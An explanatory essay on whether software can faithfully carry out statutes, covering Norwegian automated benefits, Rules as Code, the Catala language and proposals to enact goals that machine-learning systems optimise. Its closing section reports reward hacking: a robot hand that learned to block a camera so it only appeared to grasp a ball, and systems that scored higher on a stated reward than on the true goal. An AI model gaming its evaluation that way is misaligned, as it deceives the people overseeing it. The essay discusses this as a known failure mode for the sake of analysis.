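# Can Machines Carry Out What a Legislature Intended?

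## What it means for a machine to carry out a statute

Governments use software to turn legislation into decisions about particular people, such as how much tax someone owes, whether a family receives housing benefit, or which applicants get a university place. *Law and algorithms in the public domain* (Schartum, 2016) dates Norway's first fully automated legal decisions, with no human assessment at any point, to the housing benefit system of 1972. *From Legal Sources to Programming Code* (2020) describes modern taxation and national insurance as unfeasible without computers, because they would require many more office buildings and thousands of clerks.

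Software that carries out a statute can run quickly and cheaply and still depart from the law. Fidelity is the degree to which a system's decisions match what the statute, correctly interpreted, requires. It is hard to judge from the decisions alone, because several groups of people handle the law between the vote in parliament and the letter a claimant receives. It is also hard to define, because legal theorists disagree about whether legislative intent lies in the text of a statute, in its purpose or in a plan the lawmakers shared.

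### From statute to decision

Suppose a parliament enacts a statute creating a housing benefit that pays more to people who live without a partner. The statute authorizes a minister to set the details by regulation. The regulation uses a definition that Schartum takes from Welsh legislation, in which a partner is a spouse, a civil partner, or one of an unmarried couple who live together "and treat each other as spouses".

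A caseworker could apply that definition by talking to the claimant. But no public register records how two people treat each other, so an agency that wants to automate the benefit needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Schartum drafts a version of the definition that a computer could apply. An unmarried couple would count as partners if the population register had listed them at the same address for at least two years, or if it listed them at the same address and as parents of the same child. Programmers then turn the specification into code. When a claim arrives, the program fetches the register entries, tests the conditions, calculates the amount and issues the decision.

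The program has no bug in either of the next two cases. It pays the single rate to a woman who moved in with her boyfriend eighteen months ago and has no child with him, although a caseworker reading the regulation might well have found that they were a couple. Two friends who have shared a flat for three years could lose the single rate, because an address register does not distinguish friends from couples.

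### Where the chain can break

A drafting gap occurs when lawmakers enact something other than what they meant. In *From Facts to Decision Data*, Schartum imagines a rule for people who support a child under 18, where the statement of purpose and the preparatory works (the official papers behind a bill, which Nordic lawyers use as a guide to its meaning) suggest that certain disabled 18-year-olds should sometimes qualify too. A program that asks whether the child is under 18 and accepts only "yes" or "no" leaves no way to enter such a case. Who made the error depends on how one reads statutes. Someone who goes by the text alone will conclude that the law excludes these 18-year-olds and that parliament chose the age limit badly, while someone who reads the text in light of the preparatory works will conclude that the law already covers some of them and that whoever wrote the program's specification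 made the mistake.

The partner rule is an example of the translation gap between the enacted law and the specification. Vague words allow more than one reading, but a specification has to fix one, which a court might or might not accept. In *From Algorithmic Law to Automation-friendly Legislation* (2016), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, Schartum warns that project groups may be tempted into dubious interpretations when politicians demand automation and the legislation does not suit it.

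An execution gap is a difference between the specification and what the system actually does. Programming errors are the familiar cause. According to the SCL article, legal experts cannot check the program against the specification because of the code's notation and volume. They depend on test cases, which the system and human staff both work through so that the team can compare the answers. A large system contains so many possible paths that considerable doubt about its legal correctness often remains after testing.

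### Coded rules, trained models and language models

A coded-rule system applies if-then rules and formulas that people have written out. Schartum describes the basic form as "IF fact, THEN legal effect"; real provisions join many facts with AND and OR and end in a calculation. The same inputs always produce the same result, and a specialist with access to the code can trace a decision back to the rule behind it. Some large agencies still use this older technology to apply the law. *Pålitelig og tillitsverdig digital velferdsforvaltning* (Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Norwegian labour and welfare agency Nav, reports that the agency's directorate uses AI for archives, information searches, language editing, decision support and programming, but not to apply the law or process cases.

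In a learned system nobody writes the decision rule. Designers collect data on past cases, define what counts as a good result, and run a procedure that searches for the rule with the best score. The definition of a good result is the objective function, the quantity that the system is built to maximise or minimise. Its general form is:

choose f in F to minimise E[ L( f(x), y ) ], subject to gⱼ(f) ≤ cⱼ for j = 1, …, m

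Here x stands for the recorded facts of a case, such as income, rent and household size. The decision rule f takes those facts and returns an output f(x), such as "pay" or "refuse", and F is the set of rules the procedure may search. The target variable y is the measured outcome the system has to predict, which in this example is whether the claimant was in fact entitled. The loss L measures how bad the output f(x) is when the true outcome is y. E is the expected value, the average over all the cases the system will handle, which designers have to estimate from past cases. The second half of the line gives the m constraints. Each gⱼ(f) is a quantity that depends on the rule, such as total spending, and cⱼ is its upper limit, such as the budget.

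The numbers in L can decide whether a claimant is paid. Suppose the designers give a wrongful refusal a loss of 5 and a wrongful payment a loss of 1, and let p be the probability that a claimant is entitled. Paying then has an expected loss of 1 − p and refusing an expected loss of 5p, so the best rule is to pay whenever p exceeds one sixth. With equal losses, the threshold would be one half. A claimant with a one-in-three chance of being entitled would therefore be paid under the first setting but refused under the second, and a typical benefits statute contains neither setting. The choice of y matters as much. Agencies often cannot measure what is legally relevant, such as need, so they use a measurable proxy, such as past spending on a person's care.

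Learned systems also change the nature of the execution gap. Their specification consists of the objective function, the constraints and the data, and a model can satisfy all of them on past cases and still go wrong on new ones. People remain responsible for the result in a broad sense, since, as Schartum notes, they also decide how to program and train machine learning systems, even though they do not foresee all the possible effects.

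Language models are a different kind of learned system. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train them further to follow instructions. An agency could give such a model the statute and the case file and request a decision, without training a model specifically for that benefit or writing the rule in code. The model takes the statute's text as written, so it can give an answer even when the text contains a phrase like "treat each other as spouses." It is harder to establish whether the answer is right, because it can change with the wording of the request, and the reasons the model gives may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A team can also use a language model to draft a specification or code from the legal text. The result is a coded-rule system, which people can inspect before it decides anything.

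### Conditional and goal-oriented provisions

Some provisions are much closer to a program than others. A conditional provision, for example, attaches a fixed result to stated facts. One of Norway's conditions for citizenship, as Schartum describes it, is at least seven years of residence with no more than two months abroad in any calendar year. Given reliable travel records, a computer could check this condition with a few subtractions and comparisons.

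A goal-oriented provision states a goal, and perhaps the interests to weigh, and leaves the decision-maker to work out what serves that goal in each case. Norway's rules on municipal financial support are of this type, and the statute contains no formula for the amount. According to Köhler-Olsen and colleagues, the award must promote the Act's purposes, including economic security, and must not rest on irrelevant considerations, be grossly unreasonable or fall below a professionally defensible minimum. Within those limits, the official has discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances.

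Many provisions mix the two forms. Norway's National Insurance Act makes a certain benefit available only if illness is a substantial contributing cause of a person's reduced capacity for work. The provision has an if-then structure, but someone has to judge what "substantial" means for that person. Schartum mentions two ways to handle this: the system can pass the whole question to an official, or an official can judge only whether the cause is substantial and enter "yes" or "no". Köhler-Olsen and colleagues think a program can stay within some of the limits on discretion without human help. It will not weigh irrelevant considerations if it contains only relevant ones, and it can support equal treatment. But they think assessments of reasonableness need a human being.

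Conditional provisions seem well suited to coded rules. Goal-oriented provisions somewhat resemble an objective function, since both involve an end and competing interests, and proposals to let a machine optimise what the legislature wants start from that resemblance. The resemblance may be superficial, because an official who weighs interests in a single case does not normally begin with a fixed numerical weight for each.

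### Building the system as legal work

Schartum's account of Norwegian practice describes the route from legal text to running program as a legal decision-making process of at least nine steps, not just the programming of finished law. In outline, legal experts gather the relevant sources, interpret them, and resolve every problem they find within the rules and between them. They record the result as a legal specification, from which computer professionals build the programs, tables and databases. The team then tests the system, and the government decides whether to put it into use.

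Much of this work is answering questions the statute leaves open. Schartum gives the example of "retired person", which an agency might equate with membership of certain pension schemes. There are large general schemes and many small ones, and one person can belong to several, so the agency has to choose which ones count. If the law can be read to allow a machine-readable source, the agency will easily come to prefer it. Other questions concern logic, such as whether a claimant must meet all the listed conditions or only one. Sometimes the law omits a detail, as when a benefit rule uses the word "week" without stating how many days it has. For a weekly benefit of 3,500 kroner, one day is worth 500 kroner in a seven-day week, about 583 in a six-day week and 700 in a five-day week. The program must specify the number of days, even if a caseworker never meets a case that depends on it.

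Officials and courts also interpret statutes, and agencies have long issued circulars telling their staff how to read them. Schartum sees two differences. Ordinary interpretation develops over years or decades in response to actual cases, whereas a project team has to settle practically every question before the first case arrives. And an official can read a circular and decide not to follow it, while a program applies its rules every time. He concludes that the team's work resembles legislation more than the application of law, and calls it "hidden" quasi-legislation because few people outside the project learn what the team decided. He accepts that the programs are legally correct in most cases, and objects mainly to who makes the choices and how openly. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, had already identified system analysts and software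 designers as the key actors in agencies of this kind, and researchers now call them system-level bureaucrats.

More recent evidence supports this picture. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues sat in on meetings at Nav in 2023 and 2024. In one meeting, a team went through the conditions for a benefit one by one to establish what data each would need. Colleagues had already analysed the regulations, but the team had to interpret them again to agree on what each rule meant. After two hours it had finished 10 conditions and had 180 left, which would take another 36 hours at that pace. The team left a type of case to manual processing where the data was too poor or the meaning too doubtful. The researchers did not find the discussions arbitrary, but they found that teams low in the organisation were settling very basic legal questions, working to deadlines and without a common method. The study covers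 two product areas of a single agency, so it cannot show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

The Norwegian parliament has since taken up the problem of secrecy in a new Public Administration Act. Section 13 of the Act (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)*, 2025) requires agencies to document the legal content of their automated systems and to publish that documentation unless special considerations weigh against it. According to Pedersen's *Ny forvaltningslov* (2026), the Act takes effect in 2027. Publication will let outsiders see how an agency has interpreted a statute, but only after the agency has settled on that interpretation.

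### Three positions

Rules as Code is the practice of publishing or drafting legislation in a form that computers can execute. Its supporters believe that a legislature can keep control of its statutes by settling the coded version itself or having it drafted alongside the text. A more radical view is that the legislature should enact a goal and let a machine find the decisions that best achieve it. Sceptics hold that law cannot be translated into software and remain law, because it depends on words that people can keep interpreting and contesting after enactment.

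These camps disagree about whether a legislature has an intention that a system could be faithful to, whether statutory words keep their meaning in code, and whether anyone can express a statutory goal as a quantity. They also draw different lessons from systems governments have already deployed. Even perfect engineering would leave open which decisions the law allows a machine to make and whether exact execution of a statute is desirable.

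## The case for writing statutes as code

Anyone who writes a statute as a program has to show that the program represents it accurately. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, computer scientists at Imperial College London, faced this problem in 1983, when their group translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if the father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. Under the group's rule, which has the same structure, x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK on or after the day the Act came into force and has a parent who qualified on the date of birth. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) argue in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that this resemblance increases confidence that the code is accurate and makes it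 easier to update when the legislation changes.

The group did not try to define vague phrases such as "good character". The program treats such conditions as met and lists them with its answer, so a user might learn that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

Later researchers turned the resemblance between code and statute into a method, which they called isomorphism. Bench-Capon and Coenen explain in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992) that every piece of code must come from one identifiable provision. A long provision may need several pieces of code, but no piece may combine several provisions, because a lawyer could then no longer check it against a single passage. The code keeps the statute's cross-references and stays separate from the parts of the program that collect facts and answer queries. If parliament amends section 12, the maintainers find the code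 for section 12 and change it.

Bench-Capon and Coenen found one project encouraging because three developers, two of them new to legal systems, built a pilot in six person-months, but they acknowledged that a single case proves little. Isomorphism helps a maintainer find the code for a provision, but an amendment can affect much more of the program. The Nationality Act shows how one provision can affect many rules. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry after the birth, and legitimacy affects who counts as the father. Sergot's group therefore had to replace "x is a parent of y" with "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that mentioned parents.

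### What supporters want to replace

*Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper quoted by the legal research project COHUBICOL, presents Rules as Code as a fundamental transformation of rulemaking. Supporters want to translate rules into code once and in public, because agencies and vendors now do it separately and mostly out of sight.

Advocates usually use tax as their example. The law professor Sarah Lawsky, as described in Communications of the ACM, says that commercial packages such as TurboTax encode the government's tax forms, which are not law. The officials who design the forms have already made the hard judgments about what the statute means. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a French income tax system from 1990 with 80,000 lines of code in a language that only a handful of experts can audit. The paper also cites an error by the US tax agency during the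 Covid-19 pandemic that left nearly a million Americans with the wrong relief payment or none.

A single official coded version of a statute would let citizens and advocacy groups inspect the rules, and vendors could build on it without interpreting the statute again. But any mistakes in it would affect everyone who relied on it, so the case for an official version depends on its being checked more thoroughly than private ones.

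Supporters also appeal to equal treatment. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, point out that coders can read the same provision differently, so people in the same position may get different results. Their example is an EU regulation on drivers' hours, which digital tachographs help to enforce. The regulation defines terms such as "driving time", but they are still difficult to calculate, and courts in Spain, France and Germany have had to settle disputes. Guintchev and colleagues do not take sides between natural and formal language. Formal language removes much of the ambiguity, but non-experts cannot read it, and a decision based on it may come without explicit reasons.

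The third expected benefit is that drafters would find ambiguities before a bill becomes law. The legal scholar Layman Allen proposed this in the 1950s, as Ma and Wilson (2021) recount in *The Legislative Recipe*. One of his examples was the word "unless". If a rule says that a seller need not pay a refund unless the goods are faulty, it is unclear whether the seller must pay when the goods are faulty. Allen counted eight possible readings of a section on when a seller may rescind a sale, although courts tended to adopt only one, because other sections of the statute supported it. A drafter who has to write the rule in logic must choose between such readings while parliament can still change the text.

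The size of this benefit is uncertain. Sergot's group found fewer ambiguities in the Nationality Act than it had expected, and could usually tell which reading the drafters intended. Ma and Wilson write that ambiguity in the structure of a sentence is often accidental, while ambiguity in the meaning of a word is often deliberate. Lawmakers will probably welcome help with the accidental cases, but they may resist settling the meaning of a word they left vague so that opposing parties could vote for the same bill.

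### The specification problem

Denis Merigoux, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, treats these difficulties as part of a general problem in software engineering. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (2022), he writes that a programmer has to express an informal intention in a formal language that allows no ambiguity. Statutes are an awkward starting point because lawmakers write them to record a political compromise that all sides can accept.

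Some statutes set out a calculation, such as the steps from a taxpayer's income to the tax due. Merigoux calls these process-constrained. Result-constrained statutes require the outcome to have certain properties but leave the method open. French law, for example, requires each university to admit a minimum percentage of students with state scholarships. The designers of Parcoursup, the national admissions system, built this requirement into the matching algorithm. Researchers then tried to connect the code formally to the published description of the algorithm, but technical difficulties stopped them from finishing.

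Both types of statute contain ambiguities, which Merigoux ranks by how hard they are to fix. Unclear punctuation or a badly placed "and" is fairly easy to fix. If two articles set different amounts for the same thing and it is unclear which prevails, lawmakers can clarify what they intended. Vague concepts are harder to fix because the legislature may have left them vague on purpose.

Agencies rely on test cases, which can cover only part of a large program. The French income tax program, for example, has several thousand input variables, and different combinations of them trigger different provisions. Merigoux therefore wants lawyers to help review the code itself.

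He and his colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, to make this possible. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph directly after it. A programmer and a lawyer work through the file together. The programmer proposes a rough translation, and the lawyer looks for a case that breaks it. For instance, a programmer coding a family benefit might assume that each child belongs to one household, until the lawyer mentions parents who share custody.

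Merigoux and colleagues tried Catala on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts part of the profit from selling a home. The seller must have owned and used the home for two of the last five years. Catala has no built-in year, so the coders had to specify its length, which a regulation sets at 365 days. They also had to state that the periods of ownership and use need not overlap. Lawsky, who teaches the section every year, spent hours debating a fine point of it with Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's designers.

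The team also coded the French family benefits in Catala and found a bug in the official implementation. This is good evidence that the method can catch errors, though it comes from the language's own designers. They also have a mathematical proof, but it covers only the core steps that turn Catala into executable code. The proof helps close the execution gap, but the translation from statute to Catala still depends on the lawyer and the programmer.

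### A general rule with two exceptions

Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many sections later. Catala follows this order by using default logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception displaces it. Merigoux and colleagues write a rule with two exceptions in this form:

⟨ e₁, e₂ | p : c ⟩

Here p is the condition of the general rule, c is its result, and e₁ and e₂ are the exceptions, each with its own condition and result. The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program returns that exception's result. If neither applies and p is true, it returns c. If both apply, it reports a conflict and stops.

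Suppose a housing benefit pays 3,000 kroner a month. One exception raises this to 4,000 for claimants with a child, and another lowers it to 1,500 for claimants who live in their parents' home. In Catala's terms, p is always true, c is 3,000, e₁ is the first exception, and e₂ is the second.

| Claimant | Exceptions not ranked | Parental-home exception ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| No child, own home | 3,000 | 3,000 |
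| Child, own home | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| No child, parents' home | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Child, parents' home | Conflict, no amount | 1,500 |

The last claimant is a young mother who lives with her own parents. Both exceptions apply to her, and the statute does not rank them. To resolve the conflict, the team goes back to the legal sources or to the legislature. If they find that the lower amount should prevail, the coder marks the parental-home rule as an exception to the child rule. The program then checks the parental-home rule first and pays her 1,500.

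A conventional program could hide the problem. It pays her 4,000 if it tests for a child first and 1,500 if it tests for the parental home first. The programmer may have written the tests in one order or the other without noticing that it mattered.

### Who chooses the reading

This partly answers the objection that coders silently choose between readings of the law. Catala detects some conflicts, but only when the program runs on a case in which both exceptions apply. Unless someone tests a case like the young mother's before the agency starts paying benefits, the conflict will first appear in her claim. A coder can also rank the exceptions without consulting anyone. If the problem is a vague word, the program will not report an error.

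Even careful coders make such choices. The Nationality Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as if the child had been born there to a qualifying parent. Sergot's group thought this implied citizenship from birth, but nobody would know the exact date of birth, so the program uses the date the child was found. The difference is small, and the group explained the choice in its article, but an agency might never publish a similar one.

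Merigoux accepts much of the objection. He writes that a legal expert system reflects only the views and interests of its designer, and that it binds users to a reading they might have contested in court. As a partial remedy, he suggests a special court that would rule on imaginary cases while a system is being developed. Its rulings would carry less weight than ordinary judgments, but the project team would no longer decide alone how to interpret the law.

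Another remedy is to code more than one reading. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), also by Kowalski and Sergot, accepts single-interpretation systems for routine administration. For testing proposed legislation and advising citizens, it recommends systems with several, possibly conflicting, interpretations. Each additional reading takes more work, and nobody can foresee them all. Critics such as the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt object more fundamentally that fixing meaning in advance keeps the law from adapting.

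Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) extend the idea of multiple answers with s(LAW), a system that represents discretion as a set of lawful options. They tested it on the rules for secondary school places in the Madrid region. When a school has too many applicants, the rules award points for things like having siblings at the school, living or working nearby, and low family income. Each school may also award a few points for "other circumstances", such as being the child of a former pupil, but may not use them to favour a religion or a high IQ.

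The system uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the same facts and rules can support several consistent sets of conclusions. It checks the fixed criteria, then presents the remaining options, each with a justification in ordinary language, and the school chooses among them. It handles vague terms in a similar way, including "force majeure", an exceptional event beyond anyone's control. Such events can justify departing from the normal rules, but nobody can list them all in advance.

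This matches the statute better than a program that gives every school the same formula for its discretionary points. It works here partly because discretion covers only a small part of the procedure and the permitted choices are fairly easy to state. An official deciding what level of support is reasonable for a particular family has no comparable list of options. Arias and colleagues do not propose automating the final choice, and they note that most Spanish legal scholars oppose full automation of discretionary decisions.

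### Drafting law for automation

Governments can also change the statute to suit the machine. According to Schartum's SCL article, officials in several branches of Norwegian administration are amending the law to replace discretionary conditions with facts that a computer can fetch from a register. Since 2018, Denmark has had a policy of digital-ready legislation, meaning law that agencies can administer digitally.

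When a statute is written as code, the legislature chooses the interpretation instead of the project team. If parliament itself enacts the two-year address rule for partners, nobody in the agency has to decide what it means to "treat each other as spouses". The system can then follow the new text almost perfectly.

Rewriting a statute to fit the available data may make a system follow the law more faithfully at the expense of what lawmakers originally wanted. Under the new wording, a woman who moved in with her boyfriend eighteen months ago counts as single, and two friends who share a flat count as a couple. If parliament wanted to distinguish couples from other households, the old wording expressed that aim better.

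Schartum argues that politicians should make this trade openly, and that they may also decide to keep human assessment and draft "automation-cautious" law. This is convincing if lawmakers know who will gain and lose, but much less so if a ministry presents the new definition as a technical update. Software such as LexImpact, which a team at the French National Assembly developed, can help by letting legislators estimate the effects of a proposed reform.

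As a further safeguard, Merigoux recommends that the law state the purpose of a calculation before giving the formula. One article of the French Social Security Code makes family benefits depend on household income and the number of dependent children, and another supplies the formula. Once both articles are written as computer code, anyone can check mathematically that the amount varies with income and the number of children. The check would catch a redrafted formula that omitted either factor. It could not establish whether the amounts were generous enough, because the first article sets no standard for that.

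### Pairing code with unchanged text

Lawmakers who do not want to redraft a statute can keep its wording and publish code beside it. Catala files already pair legal text with code in this way. The text remains the law, so a court can still reject the coded reading, and deliberately open-ended words stay as parliament wrote them. But the code is then only an interpretation, which someone has to check and maintain.

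*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar pairing to the control of AI agents, software that selects and takes actions without a person approving each one. It proposes "smart legal instruments" whose clauses a computer evaluates when an agent acts. A clause can bring in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. The proposal is an architecture, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

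The main practical obstacle to pairing is that few people can work in both law and code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes writing law as code from the start as rigorous but dependent on these few people, and writing it in English for software to translate as easier but unsafe without verification. It recommends that language models translate, formal systems verify and humans adjudicate.

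Several recent projects follow roughly this pattern. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a system for translating Article 6 of the EU's data protection regulation, which covers when an organisation may process personal data. A language model turns the article into if-then rules and then into a program, legal experts check and correct the output, and the finished program can produce readable explanations of its decisions. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses Python and sorts legal content into classes such as rules, exemptions and references. A compliance officer can then trace each provision to its code and test it. This is close to what Bench-Capon and Coenen wanted from isomorphism, except that a machine now produces the first draft.

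Resemblance to the text is a weaker safeguard in these projects, because a fluent translation can still be wrong. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) therefore compares the results of coded rules with records from outside the system, using the rules on which Korean firms count as small or medium-sized. The comparison includes transitional provisions, which determine whether the old or new version of a rule applies to a case. The paper also cites work on German statutes in which language models had to merge amendments into the existing text and got only half of the individual steps exactly right. An agency that used such a model to update its code would need a person to check every amendment.

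## The case for enacting a goal that a machine optimises

Coded rules stay the same until someone rewrites them. If rents double, a housing benefit program keeps paying the old amounts, even if parliament created the benefit to keep housing affordable. Under a more radical proposal, the legislature would enact the goal itself, and a machine-learning system would find the decisions that best achieve it and revise them as conditions change.

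*Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) uses that term for regulatory arrangements in which a complex algorithm or other artificial agent serves "either to define a legal norm or to guide its implementation". These range from ordinary rules whose enforcement relies heavily on an algorithm to statutes that contain the algorithm, so that its output is the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, and Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, see both promise and danger in the idea.

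One proposed example is refugee resettlement. An agency would adopt as its regulation a machine learning instrument that selects people and families for the national programme. The regulation would leave open who gets a place, and the instrument would work that out from more information than an official could easily combine. It would also update itself as migration patterns, the climate and regional economies changed.

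In another example, the legislature enacts a pollution limit for factories as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such an algorithm takes an action, observes what follows, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts to choose high-scoring actions more often. Here, it sets a limit, observes how factories and their customers respond, and sets the next limit accordingly.

### Stating the goal and its price

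The designers of a learned system must put a number on each kind of bad result. Cuéllar and Huq call the resulting formula a cost function, and they see this requirement as a chance to show the public the goal of a regulation and the trade-offs within it.

A simple version of the pollution example shows what the legislature would have to state. Suppose the algorithm must

choose the limit a to minimise h · Q(a) + C(a)

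where Q(a) is the number of tonnes the factories emit each day under limit a, C(a) is what it costs them to comply, and h is the harm from one tonne, expressed in money. Suppose also that the factories always emit as much as the limit allows. Limits of 100, 80 and 60 tonnes cost them nothing, $500 and $1,500 a day. Later, cheaper filters reduce the last two costs to $300 and $900.

| Daily limit | Total cost, h = $40 | Total cost, h = $60 | Total cost, h = $40, cheaper filters |
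|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | $4,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 80 tonnes | $3,700 | $5,300 | $3,500 |
| 60 tonnes | $3,900 | $5,100 | $3,300 |

With the original filters, the best limit is 80 tonnes if each tonne does $40 of harm and 60 tonnes if it does $60. A conventional statute might require limits that are feasible and environmentally tolerable without putting a dollar figure on the harm. A statute that enacted this formula would have to include that figure, and voters could object to it.

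But legislators may be unable to agree on the figure. A majority for cleaner air can split over whether a tonne of pollution does $40 or $60 of harm. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr support wider use of machine learning in government, but they acknowledge this difficulty in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), quoting Cuéllar's remark that agreement in general terms rarely produces consensus on implementation. They also ask who should have the power to turn a moral judgment into a ratio between two kinds of error, and whether anyone can. If the legislature leaves the figure blank, a junior analyst at the agency may fill it in without realising how much depends on it. The machine would then optimise an explicit goal that the legislature did not choose.

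### Adapting without new legislation

Legislatures act only occasionally. In the United States, both chambers have to pass a bill and the president normally has to sign it, so a statute can stay unchanged long after the facts have changed. Cuéllar and Huq argue that a learning algorithm would let a legislature pass a law with a built-in way of updating it. In the pollution example, the best limit falls from 80 to 60 tonnes once filters become cheaper, without anyone amending the statute or changing the $40. They add that this flexibility would be especially valuable if the US Supreme Court made it harder for Congress to leave the details to agencies.

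The idea has some precedent, since regulations already incorporate outside material such as industry standards. Coglianese and Lehr also give a small working example from Los Angeles, where a machine-learning system controls the traffic lights. The lights determine the rule for each driver at each moment, and no official can really explain why a given light changes when it does.

For most rules, however, they imagine a more limited role for algorithms than in the self-adjusting pollution limit. An algorithm would help select a rule, which the agency would issue in the usual form. If the agency reran the algorithm on new data and got a different answer, it would have to repeat the rulemaking procedure, including public comment, unless it had good cause not to. They expect agencies to claim that exception often in fast-moving fields. They also mention rules that, like the pollution limit, would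 state only that an algorithm will decide continuously, but they warn that these may conflict with an agency's duty to give reasons.

### Leaving less to the agency

The third benefit concerns what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent to do something the principal needs done. Here the legislature is the principal and the agency is the agent. The legislature cannot set a limit for every factory, so it enacts a general goal and authorises the agency to do the rest. The agency soon knows far more than the legislature about the factories and how hard its own staff are working.

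The agency may also want something different from what the legislature wants. Cuéllar and Huq mention regulators who have their own policy preferences, are too close to the industry, or slack off. If the agency sets a lenient limit, the legislature cannot easily tell whether the facts justified it or the regulator was favouring the industry. Some decisions will therefore depart from what the legislature wanted, and economists call the resulting loss an agency cost.

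Courts can correct some of these decisions, but opponents can also sue to delay a good regulation, and an agency with a small budget may drop one because it fears a lawsuit. Companies that expect judges to review regulations have a reason to lobby over who becomes a judge.

Under the proposal, the legislature puts its judgment into the algorithm at the start, leaving little discretion for anyone to misuse later. A regulator friendly to industry cannot raise the limit from 60 tonnes to 80, because the algorithm calculates the limit from the enacted $40. Cuéllar and Huq expect translating legal standards into code and back to use fewer resources than the lawsuits it would replace, though they give no figures.

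Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, makes a similar argument about the thousands of officials who run large national programmes. He cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one office of the Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims in the United States. One judge granted fewer than 10 percent of claims, and another granted more than 90 percent. Unless their caseloads differed enormously, at least some of these judges were applying the statute wrongly. A single system would end this variation, but any mistake in it would affect every claimant, as with a single coded version of a statute.

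The principal-agent problem remains, because few legislators can build a learning algorithm and most must rely on technologists, who become the new agents. The technologists know more than the legislators about what the objective function rewards and what the training data omits, and they may have interests of their own. Cuéllar and Huq therefore warn that "capture", in which an industry gains control over those who regulate it, can return at the design stage. The people exercising judgment are also further from the cases. The engineers who built the refugee instrument would probably know little about refugees' lives, and they would decide what matters before any particular family applied.

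Legislators may still gain, since one design is probably easier to inspect than thousands of separate decisions. Cuéllar and Huq suggest benchmark tests, explanations that people can use in practical reasoning, and oversight by courts and legislative committees. But this is largely how legislatures supervise agencies now, so some of the old burdens would return. Coglianese claims algorithms can be more accountable than officials only if their designers answer to the public and the objectives fit the legislation.

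### Optimisation as a reason

American agencies have to give reasons for their rules. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, a rule is normally unlawful if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Machine-learning systems make it harder to give reasons because they find patterns in data but do not establish causes. An official cannot use one to show that regulating an activity will reduce a harm because the activity causes it.

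Coglianese and Lehr, in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, answer that existing law does not require a causal explanation of this kind. They think officials can justify a rule by showing that it optimises a well-constructed objective function relevant to the policy. The agency would disclose the objective, the method and the input variables, but a contractor's mathematical techniques might stay secret. Coglianese and Lehr therefore accept that the public may learn why the agency adopted a rule without fully learning how the system arrived at it.

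They expect judges to accept this, because courts usually defer to agencies on technical predictions. Also in 1983, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that long-term storage of radioactive waste would have no environmental impact. The Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

The main example is a workplace safety rule. Officials first write a set of possible rules, including no rule at all, and an objective function that scores the results. A simulation then represents employers as agents that try to maximise profit. A learning algorithm works out each employer's best response to each possible rule, which may be to comply or to take the risk of breaking it. Finally, a simulated regulator selects the rule whose effects score highest.

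Officials need the simulation because they cannot learn directly from past data what a new rule would cause. Those data come from a world without the rule, and officials can invent realistic data only if they already understand how the system works. Coglianese and Lehr think this is possible for a problem like moving infectious patients around a hospital, where how disease spreads is fairly well understood. It is less likely for complex financial products or advanced industrial plants. An agency may prove that a rule scores best in its model, but this is a good reason to adopt the rule only if real employers behave much like the simulated ones.

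Much also depends on the words "well-constructed". A rule should fail the *State Farm* test if its objective function omitted something that Congress had told the agency to consider, however well the algorithm optimised that function. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, under which courts had accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and therefore whether the objective matches it, though an agency can still hope for deference on its modelling.

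Another difficulty is that a refugee family would not learn why it was turned down if the agency explained only that its instrument makes good selections on the whole.

### Misspecified rewards and drift

Cuéllar and Huq themselves warn that the legal standard could evolve in ways nobody wanted if someone specifies the reward function wrongly or companies learn to manipulate the algorithm.

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) describes a laboratory example of this. Researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human evaluator, watching through a camera, judged that it had grasped a ball. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Experienced researchers had failed to foresee this in a tightly controlled setting. A pollution statute that rewarded low readings at monitoring stations could fail in the same way, because the algorithm might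 select limits that pushed emissions to places without monitors. Nay also cites experiments in which more capable systems often scored higher on the stated reward and lower on the true goal. More capable systems could therefore worsen the effects of a badly written objective.

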